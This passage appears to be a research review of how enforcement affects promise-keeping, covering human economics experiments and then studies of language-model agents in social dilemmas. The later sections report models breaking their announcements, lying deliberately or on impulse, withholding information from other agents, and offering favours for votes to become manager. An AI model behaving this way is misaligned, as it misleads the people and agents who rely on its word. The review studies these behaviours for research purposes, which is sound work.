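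The experiment had 3,003 participants, all US residents recruited online, with about 750 in each of four conditions. In the baseline, nobody could send messages. In the compulsory condition, players 2 to 5 each had to tell the player before them either "I promise to Pass" or "I promise to Take". In the voluntary condition, they could also stay silent, and the player before them could see that they had sent no message. The fee condition was the same as the voluntary one, except that sending a message cost 5 points. Nobody enforced the promises in any condition.

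| Condition | Promised to pass | Kept that promise | Passed, all players | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 61% | 7.2% |
| Compulsory, free | 81% | 78% | 69% | 14.6% |
| Voluntary, free | 60% | 81% | 64% | 10.4% |
| Voluntary, 5-point fee | 27% | 82% | 60% | 7.6% |

Compulsory promises significantly increased passing compared with the baseline, whereas voluntary and paid promises did not. The small rise from 61% to 69% doubled the chance of completing the chain, because five people in a row must pass to complete it.

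The fee reduced uptake by more than half but had no significant effect on compliance. The figures for kept promises cover only 450 of the 600 people in each condition who could send a message, which suggests the figures leave out one of the four positions. If that is the last position, where the temptation to take is greatest, the true rates of promise-keeping may be lower.

Casal and colleagues found that people who received a paid promise were no more likely to pass than people who received a free one. They had expected paid promises to be more convincing, since only a sincere player would bother to pay. The payoffs may explain why they weren't. If a promise from player 5 would persuade player 4 to pass instead of taking, it would gain player 5 an extra 25 points if he intends to pass, but 45 if he intends to take. A cheat should therefore be willing to pay more for the promise than an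 honest player. A fee can screen out cheats only if they gain less from the commitment than honest parties do, which usually requires some enforcement.

The fee also made silence harder to interpret. In the voluntary condition, 39% of those who stayed silent went on to pass. In the fee condition 52% did, presumably because many cooperative people did not think a message was worth 5 points.

It is less clear why compulsory promises worked. Casal and colleagues suggest that people dislike contradicting their own declarations, or that they took the requirement to promise as a sign that cooperating was the proper thing to do. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The stakes were also low, since completing the chain earned each player £1.50 and the median participant finished in about three minutes. Still, a test that makes every agent state its intention before acting resembles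 the compulsory condition, and could produce more cooperation than a market in which agents can stay silent.

### Courts that punish some breaches

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, studied enforcement that works only some of the time. In their game, a first mover decides whether to offer a contract. Without one, both players get $0.50. If the second mover performs the contract, both get $1.50. If the second mover breaches it, a court enforces it with probability p, and the first mover gets $1.50 and the second $1.20. If the court does not enforce it, the first mover gets $0.20 and the second $2.50.

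| p | Second mover's expected payoff from breach | First mover's expected payoff if the partner breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 0.5 | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 0.9 | $1.33 | $1.37 |

A payoff-maximising second mover performs only if p is above about 0.77. But once p is above about 0.23, a first mover does better by offering a contract, even to someone who is certain to cheat. Between these values, first movers have no reason to care whom they deal with, so cheats get as many contracts as honest people and earn more from each one.

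Bohnet and colleagues argue that this gradually erodes honesty, an effect economists call crowding out. But when p is below 0.23, first movers should deal only with people they trust. Honest people then get more contracts and earn more, so honesty spreads. In this model, intermediate enforcement is the worst of the three in the long run, because strong enforcement deters cheats and weak enforcement makes everybody careful.

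The experiment involved 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard. In the five main sessions they played nine rounds with changing partners. The enforcement probability was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for the first three rounds and 0.1 for the last six. After each round everyone learned how many people had offered contracts and how many had performed them.

In the first three rounds, second movers performed 51% of contracts under weak enforcement (p = 0.1), 32% under intermediate enforcement (p = 0.5) and 86% under strong enforcement (p = 0.9). First movers offered contracts about half the time under weak enforcement and almost always under intermediate enforcement, so similar shares of all possible deals succeeded, 26% and 30% respectively. Intermediate enforcement therefore did worse than weak enforcement on compliance but not on completed trade.

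After p fell to 0.1 everywhere, the performance rate climbed from 41% in round 4 to 77% in round 9. In a statistical analysis pooling the five sessions, Bohnet and colleagues found that second movers performed more often the longer their group had experienced weak enforcement, and less often if it had experienced intermediate enforcement. Crowding out would produce both effects.

The published counts for individual sessions are less consistent. At Berkeley, second movers performed 82% of contracts in the last six rounds if p had been low from the start, and 32% if it had begun at the intermediate level. At Harvard the order was reversed, with 65% after low enforcement and 88% after intermediate. Each of these figures comes from a single session, so the evidence that intermediate enforcement does lasting harm comes mainly from one Berkeley session.

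The experiment also differs from the model in what first movers knew. In the model, honesty dies out under weak enforcement unless first movers have some idea of who is honest, as an appendix to the paper shows. The participants were anonymous and saw only group totals, so something else must explain why compliance rose. Second movers may have worried that cheating would discourage first movers from offering contracts in later rounds, but compliance did not collapse in the last round, when that concern no longer applied.

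In a sixth session, the same pairs stayed together for all nine rounds, starting with intermediate enforcement. Nearly all of them traded successfully until the final round. All eight pairs completed a contract in round 8, but no first mover offered one in round 9. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round after p fell to 0.1, but only the final round matched that prediction.

No direct replication of the history effect seems to exist. *To friends everything, to strangers the law?* (Panganiban, 2015) comes closest. It had 180 people in Jena play the contract game once, choosing an action for each of nine values of p from 0.1 to 0.9. Contract offers and performance both generally increased with p, with no dip in the middle, though ten of the 90 second movers chose to perform at every value. The overall pattern counts against the idea that intermediate enforcement immediately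 makes people less honest. The study doesn't test gradual crowding out, because participants had no earlier rounds to learn from. Seeing all nine probabilities together may also have encouraged them to choose a tidy rule.

Panganiban also randomly gave people red or yellow armbands. Second movers were more likely to perform for a partner with the same colour, although the colours did not affect the payoffs. First movers did not offer significantly more contracts to partners with the same colour.

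Other experiments found that small penalties can backfire even without any history. Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, let people steal from one another and varied the fine and the chance of detection. An earlier version, Hörisch and Strassmair (2007), *Do negative incentives encourage stealing?*, describes the design. One player had 90 units, and the other, who had 50, could steal any amount. A detected thief gained nothing and paid a fine. With no chance of detection, stealing everything left the thief with 140. With a 60% chance of detection and a fine of 20, it left the thief with 74 on average, still more than the 50 they would have kept by not stealing. Someone maximising their average payoff would therefore have stolen everything in both cases.

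On average, people stole more as penalties increased, until the penalties were high. This may be because about half the participants were selfish and responded only to large penalties, while the rest cared about fairness until a fine made stealing seem like something they could pay for. But *Deterrence Works for Criminals* reports a stealing experiment with German prison inmates and students in which the threat of punishment reduced theft in both groups, so small penalties evidently do not always backfire.

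Removing enforcement may matter as much as its level. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* summarises research in which people who had lived under contract enforcement became less trusting or trustworthy after its removal than people who had never had it. In Kuwabara's own experiments, which simulated an online market, reputation systems did not have this effect and could even reinforce trust. This may be because a good reputation gives people credit for being honest, whereas under a strictly enforced contract nobody can tell whether they would have been honest anyway.

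### Choosing a group, a contract or a partner

In most of these experiments the researchers set the level of enforcement, but in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants choose. Before each of 30 rounds of a public goods game, 84 participants joined either a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another or a group without these sanctions. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, nearly everyone had moved there and was contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

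The ability to leave helped cooperation here because people had somewhere better to go. Their initial choices would have poorly predicted what they wanted after some experience. An experiment that offers agents an enforcement scheme only once, before they have seen what happens without it, may therefore underestimate how many would choose it.

People sometimes choose the less enforceable arrangement. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, let employers choose between contracts for work that was costly to monitor. An incentive contract imposed a limited fine if a check revealed low effort, but the check worked only one time in three. Under a bonus contract, the employer merely announced that they might pay extra for good work. Since a payoff-maximising employer would never pay the bonus, a payoff-maximising worker would make no effort to earn it. Yet employers mostly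 chose bonus contracts, and workers made more effort under them.

This appears to be because enough employers were fair-minded to make the bonus worth working for. Trust alone was not enough, since contracts that only paid a generous wage in advance did worse than the incentive contracts. The bonus came after the work, so the employer could respond to what the worker had done.

Long relationships give both sides more chances to respond. *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) compared markets in which a third party enforced the quality of work with markets in which nobody did. With enforcement, people traded mostly in one-off deals and did not care who their partner was. Without it, many formed long relationships if they could recognise each other. Employers shared the gains generously and dropped workers who performed badly. Because there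 were more workers than jobs, losing a good employer was a penalty, so employers could enforce quality by threatening to end the relationship.

Whether such relationships form can depend on what people expect at the outset. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, set up markets with seven employers and ten workers who traded for 15 periods. Workers could always choose how hard to work, whatever their contract required. Before trading began, the experimenters showed some employers examples of trustworthy workers from earlier sessions and showed others examples of untrustworthy ones. They then compared three contracting environments:

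- **Weak:** employers could break their wage promises, and nobody could recognise former partners.
- **Medium:** wage promises were binding, but nobody could recognise former partners.
- **Strong:** wage promises were binding, and employers could recognise workers they had dealt with before.

In the weak environment, wages and effort were low whatever employers initially believed. In the medium environment, optimistic employers offered higher wages and got more effort in return, but not enough to cover the cost, and their offers fell over time. Optimism produced a large and lasting gain only in the strong environment, where initially optimistic employers could pay well, see who responded and keep those workers. Pessimistic employers offered low wages from the start, so they never found out which workers would have reciprocated.

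Improving either enforcement or trust achieved little when the other was weak. Bartling and colleagues' explanation is that stronger enforcement makes a cooperative equilibrium possible without removing the uncooperative one, and people's initial beliefs determine which they reach. Even the successful relationships weakened near the end of the experiment, when little future business remained to protect.

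### Predictions to test on agents

Bohnet and colleagues' contract game gives a precise benchmark for agents, because second movers who considered only expected penalties would breach every contract when p is below 0.77 and perform every contract when it is above. People performed about half of their contracts at p = 0.1 and breached one in seven at p = 0.9. An experimenter could change the payoffs, so that a model does not recognise the game, and measure compliance at many values of p. A sudden jump in compliance at the new threshold would suggest that the agent calculates expected penalties, while a dip at intermediate values would suggest something like crowding out. Each value should be tested in a separate conversation, because an agent that sees all of them together may apply one consistent rule.

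Past enforcement should make no difference to a payoff maximiser in a one-off deal, but it may have affected people. To test whether it affects AI agents, researchers could let a group of them trade under enforcement, remove it, and compare their behaviour with that of agents that never had it. They could also erase the record of earlier rounds from half of the agents, which is impossible with people, to see whether any effect comes from that record.

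An unenforced promise also leaves the expected penalty at zero. If agents resemble people, it will still affect compliance, mainly for the agent that made it. A simple test would have one agent make a promise and then give the decision either to that agent or to a fresh copy that has read the same conversation. In Vanberg's experiment, the corresponding change of partner lowered cooperation by 19 percentage points. A copy may treat the promise as its own because it is the same model, so the test should also include a replacement agent from a different developer.

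Both the arithmetic and the human evidence suggest that a fee already paid should not affect whether an agent keeps its commitment. It is still unclear which agents will pay. Among people, a fee discouraged many who would have cooperated from making a promise, and the promises still made were no more reliable. Researchers can check for this in agents by recording what each one does after declining to commit as well as after committing.

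Partner choice will be the hardest of these results to reproduce with AI agents. It worked among people because only some workers returned generosity, and employers could learn which ones did by trying them out. Copies of one model with the same instructions may all behave alike, leaving little reason to prefer one over another. Testing whether the freedom to leave supports cooperation therefore requires a mixture of models or instructions, including some agents that will cheat when they can.

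## Language model agents at the two extremes: unenforced promises and free binding contracts

The two extremes for language model agents are announcements that nobody enforces (p = 0) and free contracts that software always carries out (p = 1, f = 0).

### Keeping a promise that somebody else wrote

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a public announcement and then asked what they would actually do. They used six games:

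| Game | Each player chooses | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish | The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8, and the diners split the bill equally |
| Public goods | How many of 5 tokens to contribute | The pool grows by half and all players share it equally |
| Tragedy of the commons | To catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, unless the total exceeds 3 per player, when everyone gets 0 |
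| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer | A volunteer gets 0; the others get 1 if somebody volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| El Farol bar | To go out or stay at home | Staying pays 0; going pays 10 if fewer than half go, and −5 otherwise |
| Weakest link | An effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times the player's own |

In the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, the uncooperative action gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do. With five diners, for example, choosing the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 1.2 to their share of the bill. But if everyone chooses it, each diner ends with 2, instead of the 3 they would get if everyone chose the cheaper dish. In the other four games, the best choice depends on what the others do.

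Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements rather than letting the models write them. Each prompt stated what the model and the other players had announced, told the model to maximise its payout, and asked for an action and a brief reason. The researchers tested every combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five, asking each model five times and taking the most common answer. On average, models broke their announcement in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

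Because the experiment covered every combination, a player that ignored its own announcements would still match them by accident half the time in the three games with two actions and one time in six in the three games with six actions. It would break 66.7% of its announcements overall, which is exactly what GPT-5-mini did at all three group sizes. The average of 56.6% is lower, which suggests that announcements had some influence on the models, but not much.

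Shi and colleagues sorted the broken announcements into four types by their consequences, assuming that the other players kept their word:

- **Win-win:** the player gains and the group is no worse off.
- **Selfish:** the player gains and the group is worse off.
- **Altruistic:** the player gains nothing and the group is better off.
- **Sabotaging:** neither the player nor the group gains.

Suppose three people share the lake, which collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each, which adds up to ten. If the first player catches only one, the lake survives and that player gets one fish instead of none. This is a win-win deviation, and no one seems to have a reason to object to it.

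Models made a win-win deviation 72.9% of the time when one was available. The rate was 38.4% for selfish deviations, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. The selfish rate is an average over very different models and games. In the three-player public goods game, where every profitable deviation harms the group, four of the nine models contributed less than they announced every time they announced more than zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about half the time, and Qwen3-30B never did.

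Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements to find out whether the models noticed that they were breaking a promise. GPT-5.1 scored each case from 1, for no mention of the announcement, to 5, for strategic reasoning such as pointing out that nobody could observe the final choice. About half scored 1. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models were maximising their payoffs unreflectively rather than setting out to deceive.

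However, the scores measure only what the models wrote, and the prompt called for brevity. Some providers also filter the reasoning that users can see. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B's reasoning favors keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch is five, so some of the broken promises may be unintentional.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned announcement would probably break its own too. This is uncertain, because people in Vanberg's experiment were more likely to keep their own promises than somebody else's.

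### Announcements the agents write themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the agents choose what to announce. Five agents played one of the same six games for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions privately. After each round, they saw what everyone had said and done, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings appeared in the prompt for the next plan.

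When all five agents used the same model, they broke the following shares of their announcements:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| El Farol bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

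None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the weakest-link game, where a player who expects the others to make a full effort does best by making one too. It broke most of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, where each player would rather leave the job to somebody else. A model's promise-breaking rate in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

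When GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick broke nearly all their announcements, their private plans almost always called for breaking them. In the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned in this way. It usually announced the action it had planned, then chose a different one after receiving the other agents' announcements.

The planning stage may encourage deception, because it requires an agent to state separately what it will do and what it will say. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested this by putting GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation where they could write freely and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Even when all the agents had compatible goals, about 29% of their messages were deceptive. In that setting, rounds with impulsive deception were about four times as common as rounds with planned deception,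 while among competing agents the ratio was roughly reversed. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, agents withheld information without sending a false message. A test that makes every agent announce something cannot detect this behaviour, and may lead agents that would have stayed silent to lie.

### When a broken announcement deceives nobody

In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their promises almost equally often. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average, almost as much as they would have from full cooperation. Counting broken promises would therefore barely distinguish the group that defected from the group that cooperated.

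Honesty does not guarantee cooperation either. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6% in the second, but its average payoff stayed at about 2. The agents had started to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. In the public goods game, honesty and cooperation improved together. Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 100% in the first round to 8% in the last, while its average payoff rose from 5.00, the result when nobody contributes, to 6.07. Full cooperation would have given an average payoff of 7.50.

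Agents can also have good reasons to change their minds. An agent that offers to volunteer and then hears two others do the same may sensibly withdraw. Even a planned falsehood misleads other agents only if they believe it. GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma rated their trust in one another at an average of 1.2 out of 5, so their false announcements probably fooled hardly any of them after the first round.

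A mismatch between words and actions is therefore not enough to show deception. Researchers would also need evidence that the speaker expected others to believe the announcement. To show that the announcement did harm, they would need to find a listener who relied on it and lost as a result.

### Losses when models read announcements differently

Some listeners seem to have lost in this way when Shi and colleagues put different models in the same group. One Llama agent playing the diner's dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Both gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

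According to Shi and colleagues, the Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. Speaking last lowered Llama's payoff to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and to −0.10 with Claude, even though it could see every other announcement first. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2 with Claude, neither model gained an advantage, because both always ordered the expensive dish.

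However, this explanation does not fit all the results. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. It is not clear why adding a second Llama agent turned a loss into a large gain.

A payoff gap by itself is also weak evidence of exploitation. In the El Farol game, a single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned between 7.40 and 8.55 per round, while the Llama agents earned almost nothing. The paper's text describes the gaps in this game as small, but its full results include several this large. Claude's gain did not reduce the Llama agents' payoffs, however. They nearly always stayed at home, which has a payoff of 0, and one of them could have joined Claude without overcrowding the bar.

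### Contracts that always hold

Research on binding contracts between AI agents began with systems simpler than language models. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added contracts to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They proved that if the agents can observe everything in the game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the best outcome for the group. They also developed a training method to help agents reach good outcomes in practice.

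Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, tested the idea with Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games*. Contracts greatly increased cooperation in simple games but had mixed effects in more complex ones. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed to contracts that restricted harvesting, then harvested anyway and paid the penalty. Even when a contract is certain to be enforced, an agent may break it, or may sign it without intending to keep it.

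CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game and two further dilemmas:

- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Naming 4 against 5 therefore earns 6, and repeated undercutting leads both players down to 2.
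- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the investor gets 0 and the other player gets 20.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each one to maximise its points, left the names of the games out of the prompts and ran every combination of models three times. In the contract condition, the agents went through four steps:

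1. Each agent proposed a contract that assigned a payment to every action.
2. The agents saw all the proposals and voted for any they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw settled ties.
3. Each agent decided whether to sign. The contract took effect only if everyone signed.
4. The agents chose their actions, and the program added the contract's payments to their payoffs.

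For mediation, each agent proposed a mediator with a rule for which action it would play on behalf of the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many delegated. The agents chose one mediator by the same kind of vote, and each agent then either delegated to it or picked its own action.

An agent in CoopEval could take an action that the contract penalised, but it could not withhold the payment. It also could not run out of money or stop halfway through a contract, which are among the things that make real contracts risky. A party can do both in ContractSim, a simulation of contracts that either side can break.

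Two other mechanisms relied on the agents' own responses. Under repetition, the same agents played together each time, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, agents met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done recently. An extended version of reputation also showed how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.

### Why these mechanisms can support cooperation

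Tewolde and colleagues' main theorem starts from an equilibrium s\* of the original game, such as mutual defection, and another outcome a that gives every player a higher payoff:

uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s\*) for every player i.

The theorem states that the payoffs from a can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium under contracts and mediation. The same is true of repetition and the extended version of reputation if the chance of another round is high enough. In the proof, every player plans to do their part in a and to return to s\* if anyone departs from the plan.

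For contracts, let M be larger than any gain a player could make by changing its action. The contract lets each player who does its part in a collect M from every other player. Suppose there are n players, and m of the others do their part. Player i then receives

uᵢ(doing its part) + M(n − 1) − Mm

if it does its part, and

uᵢ(any other action) − Mm

if it does not. Doing its part brings in an extra M(n − 1), which is more than it could gain in any other way, so this is its dominant action. If everyone does their part, the payments cancel out and all players receive their payoffs from a.

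By backward induction, players who expect a refusal to lead back to s\* will sign this contract, vote for it and propose it. The same reasoning applies to a mediator that plays a if everyone delegates and, if anyone doesn't, plays s\* for those who do.

Certain enforcement makes the proof simple, but unlimited payments matter just as much, because agents could offset a low enforcement probability p by agreeing on a larger payment M. One sample contract in CoopEval's prompts pays a player 18 points for one action and charges 3 for the other, a difference of 21. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payment only has to exceed 1, so a contract with that difference would make cooperation the best choice even if payments went through only one time in twenty. An experiment that lowered p without limiting payments could therefore find almost no effect.

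The theorem also promises less than the result in *Get It in Writing*, because it leaves the uncooperative equilibria in place.

### How much the agents cooperated

The payoffs below are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after the more successful models have displaced the others.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
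|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because of the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts and mediation performed about equally well, and repetition beat both in the trust game.

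The theorem covers both contracts and the extended version of reputation, so the large difference between the two must come from how the models used them. Agents cooperated less when given more information about their partners' histories. Under reputation, they were even less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs to work.

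Contracts did not produce full cooperation, partly because agents wrote poor ones. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did, but in the trust game most models made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time. Agreeing on a contract was less of a problem. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval in 70% to 90% of cases, and agents signed the winning contract even more often.

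The averages also don't show which agents gained. Contract payments can raise one agent's score and lower another's without changing the average, because they only move points between players. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude ended with 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected without a contract. That figure varied widely between runs, but it shows that a perfectly enforced contract can leave a signer worse off than no contract.

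The final column comes from replicator dynamics, a calculation that simulates users switching to more successful models. It begins with equal shares of all six models. At each step, models that earn more against the current population gain share from the others. Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps.

Without a mechanism, this process removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, lost out to models that exploited it. With contracts, mediation or repetition, selection favoured models that could sustain cooperation, and payoffs rose almost to the maximum.

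This process only reweighted results that Tewolde and colleagues had already collected, and no model learned anything. The scores near 1 therefore describe the surviving models playing mostly against one another. With weaker enforcement, the same process might instead favour agents that sign contracts and then cheat.

### Two ends of an unknown curve

*When Agents Lie* and CoopEval both tested GPT-5.2 in a public goods game where the pool grows by half. Its agents obtained about 6% of the possible gain from cooperation with unenforced announcements in *When Agents Lie*, and about 99% with binding contracts in CoopEval. The comparison is rough because the first result comes from groups of five copies and the second from mixed groups of three. Free-riding is also more tempting in the larger group, where each token contributed returns 0.3 to its contributor instead of 0.5. Still, the difference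 is large enough to suggest that agents which ignore one another's promises can respond strongly to enforceable payments.

Some of the gap might come from the process of reaching an agreement rather than from enforcement. Agents with contracts in CoopEval also drafted terms, voted, signed and read a reminder that the contract was in force. The condition without a mechanism had none of these steps. It also had no announcements, because Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk on the grounds that it cannot change the dominant action. Researchers could test this by having agents sign the same contracts and telling them that nobody will collect the payments.

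Testing only the two extremes also cannot show where cooperation breaks down between them. CoopEval did vary one relevant condition, the chance of another round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It seemed to make little difference, with an average payoff of 1.86 when the chance was 70%, 1.77 at 80% and 1.84 at 90%. But all three values are above 50%, the threshold at which a payoff maximiser can sustain cooperation in this game, so the results don't show what happens below it.

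Measuring compliance at many values of p would reveal more, but an average over models could still mislead. Suppose each of five models breaks every contract below some threshold value of p and keeps every contract above it, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Average compliance would rise from zero to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, as if agents responded gradually to enforcement. At p = 0.55 the average would be 60%, because three models would keep all their contracts and two would keep none.

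## Sanctions that are costly to impose, discretionary or anonymous

In CoopEval, software collected every payment a contract required. In other settings, another agent often has to notice a breach and decide to punish it. The enforcement probability p then depends on what that agent gains from punishing and whether anyone can bribe it to ignore the breach.

### Who pays to punish

Suppose five agents play the public goods game with 20 tokens each, and the pool grows by 60% before they split it equally. Each token contributed returns 0.32 to every player. An agent that keeps all its tokens instead of contributing them gains 13.6 and costs each of the others 6.4. Any player can punish another, and each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. Spending 5 removes 15, enough to make free-riding unprofitable.

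If the free rider then contributes everything in the next round, each of the other four gains 6.4, but only the punisher has paid 5, so each would rather someone else did the punishing. Economists call this the second-order problem, because agents can free-ride on punishment just as they can on contributions. An agent may decline to punish even if nobody else will. If the benefit lasts only one round, punishing is worth the expense only if it works at least 78% of the time, and in a known final round it is never worth it.

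One proposed remedy is to punish agents that fail to punish defectors. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tried this with eight agents in a simulated diner's dilemma. Their "moralists" always cooperated, and punished both defectors and anyone who failed to punish them. Punishment helped cooperation spread. But the prompt gave each agent its initial strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would give up some of their own payoff to punish others without being told to.

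### Giving one agent the job

A group can also appoint a single enforcer. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Hierarchical Game, in which five agents, one of them the manager, play 20 rounds with the payoffs just described. The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker three. The manager loses whatever it spends.

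Seyedin and colleagues compared a permanent manager, a manager elected every five rounds and a manager role that rotated every round. They told the agents to maximise their own earnings. In groups where every agent used the same model, Grok 3 agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one. Qwen Plus agents went from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on the type of manager, but still broke 13% to 33% of their promises. The researchers conclude that governance can change what agents do but not whether they lie about it.

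However, they counted any positive contribution as cooperation, so an agent that gave one of its 20 tokens scored the same as one that gave all 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% without a manager while contributing only half its tokens.

There is a larger problem with the comparison. Agents in the groups with managers could send messages, and agents in the baseline groups could not. A separate experiment allowed messages without a manager:

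| Condition | Grok 3 | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager | 16% | 0% |
| Messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Messages and a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

Most of the increase therefore appeared when nobody had the power to punish. The rest is too small to interpret because results varied so much between experiments. Seyedin and colleagues tested the condition without messages or a manager in two experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other.

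The mixed groups offer better evidence, because their members could always send messages. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, all six combinations cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without a manager, cooperation fell to between 80.5% and 90% in the five combinations that included Qwen, but was 99.5% in the one without Qwen. The researchers ran each combination only twice without a manager, but the results suggest that a manager helps mainly when a group contains an agent inclined to free-ride.

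The manager may not have to punish anyone. In another experiment, a permanent manager from one model supervised four workers from a different model. Agents cooperated at least 91% of the time in all six pairings, although the paper records no punishments or rewards in any of them. The threat of punishment may have been enough to sustain cooperation, or the manager's messages may have persuaded the workers to cooperate.

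When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round, agents from five of the six models privately offered favours for votes. Without the salary, only Claude and Qwen did so. Nobody enforced these bargains, and the parties kept only 18% of those the researchers could trace to the end. Elections also did little to discipline managers. Single-model groups never replaced theirs in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 out of 48.

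### Punishment that others cannot see

Seyedin and colleagues also varied what workers learned about punishments. In the transparent condition, everyone saw whom the manager had punished, by how much and why. In the hidden condition, only the target saw this. In the anonymous condition, the target saw that it had lost tokens, but not who had taken them or why.

Claude, GPT-4o and Grok each broke 0% of their promises in the transparent condition. In the anonymous condition, Claude broke 2.0%, GPT-4o broke 2.4% and Grok broke 4.3%. Qwen broke about 21% in both conditions. The paper also reports a rise for Gemini and no change for DeepSeek, although its list of experiments shows only the other four models for this test.

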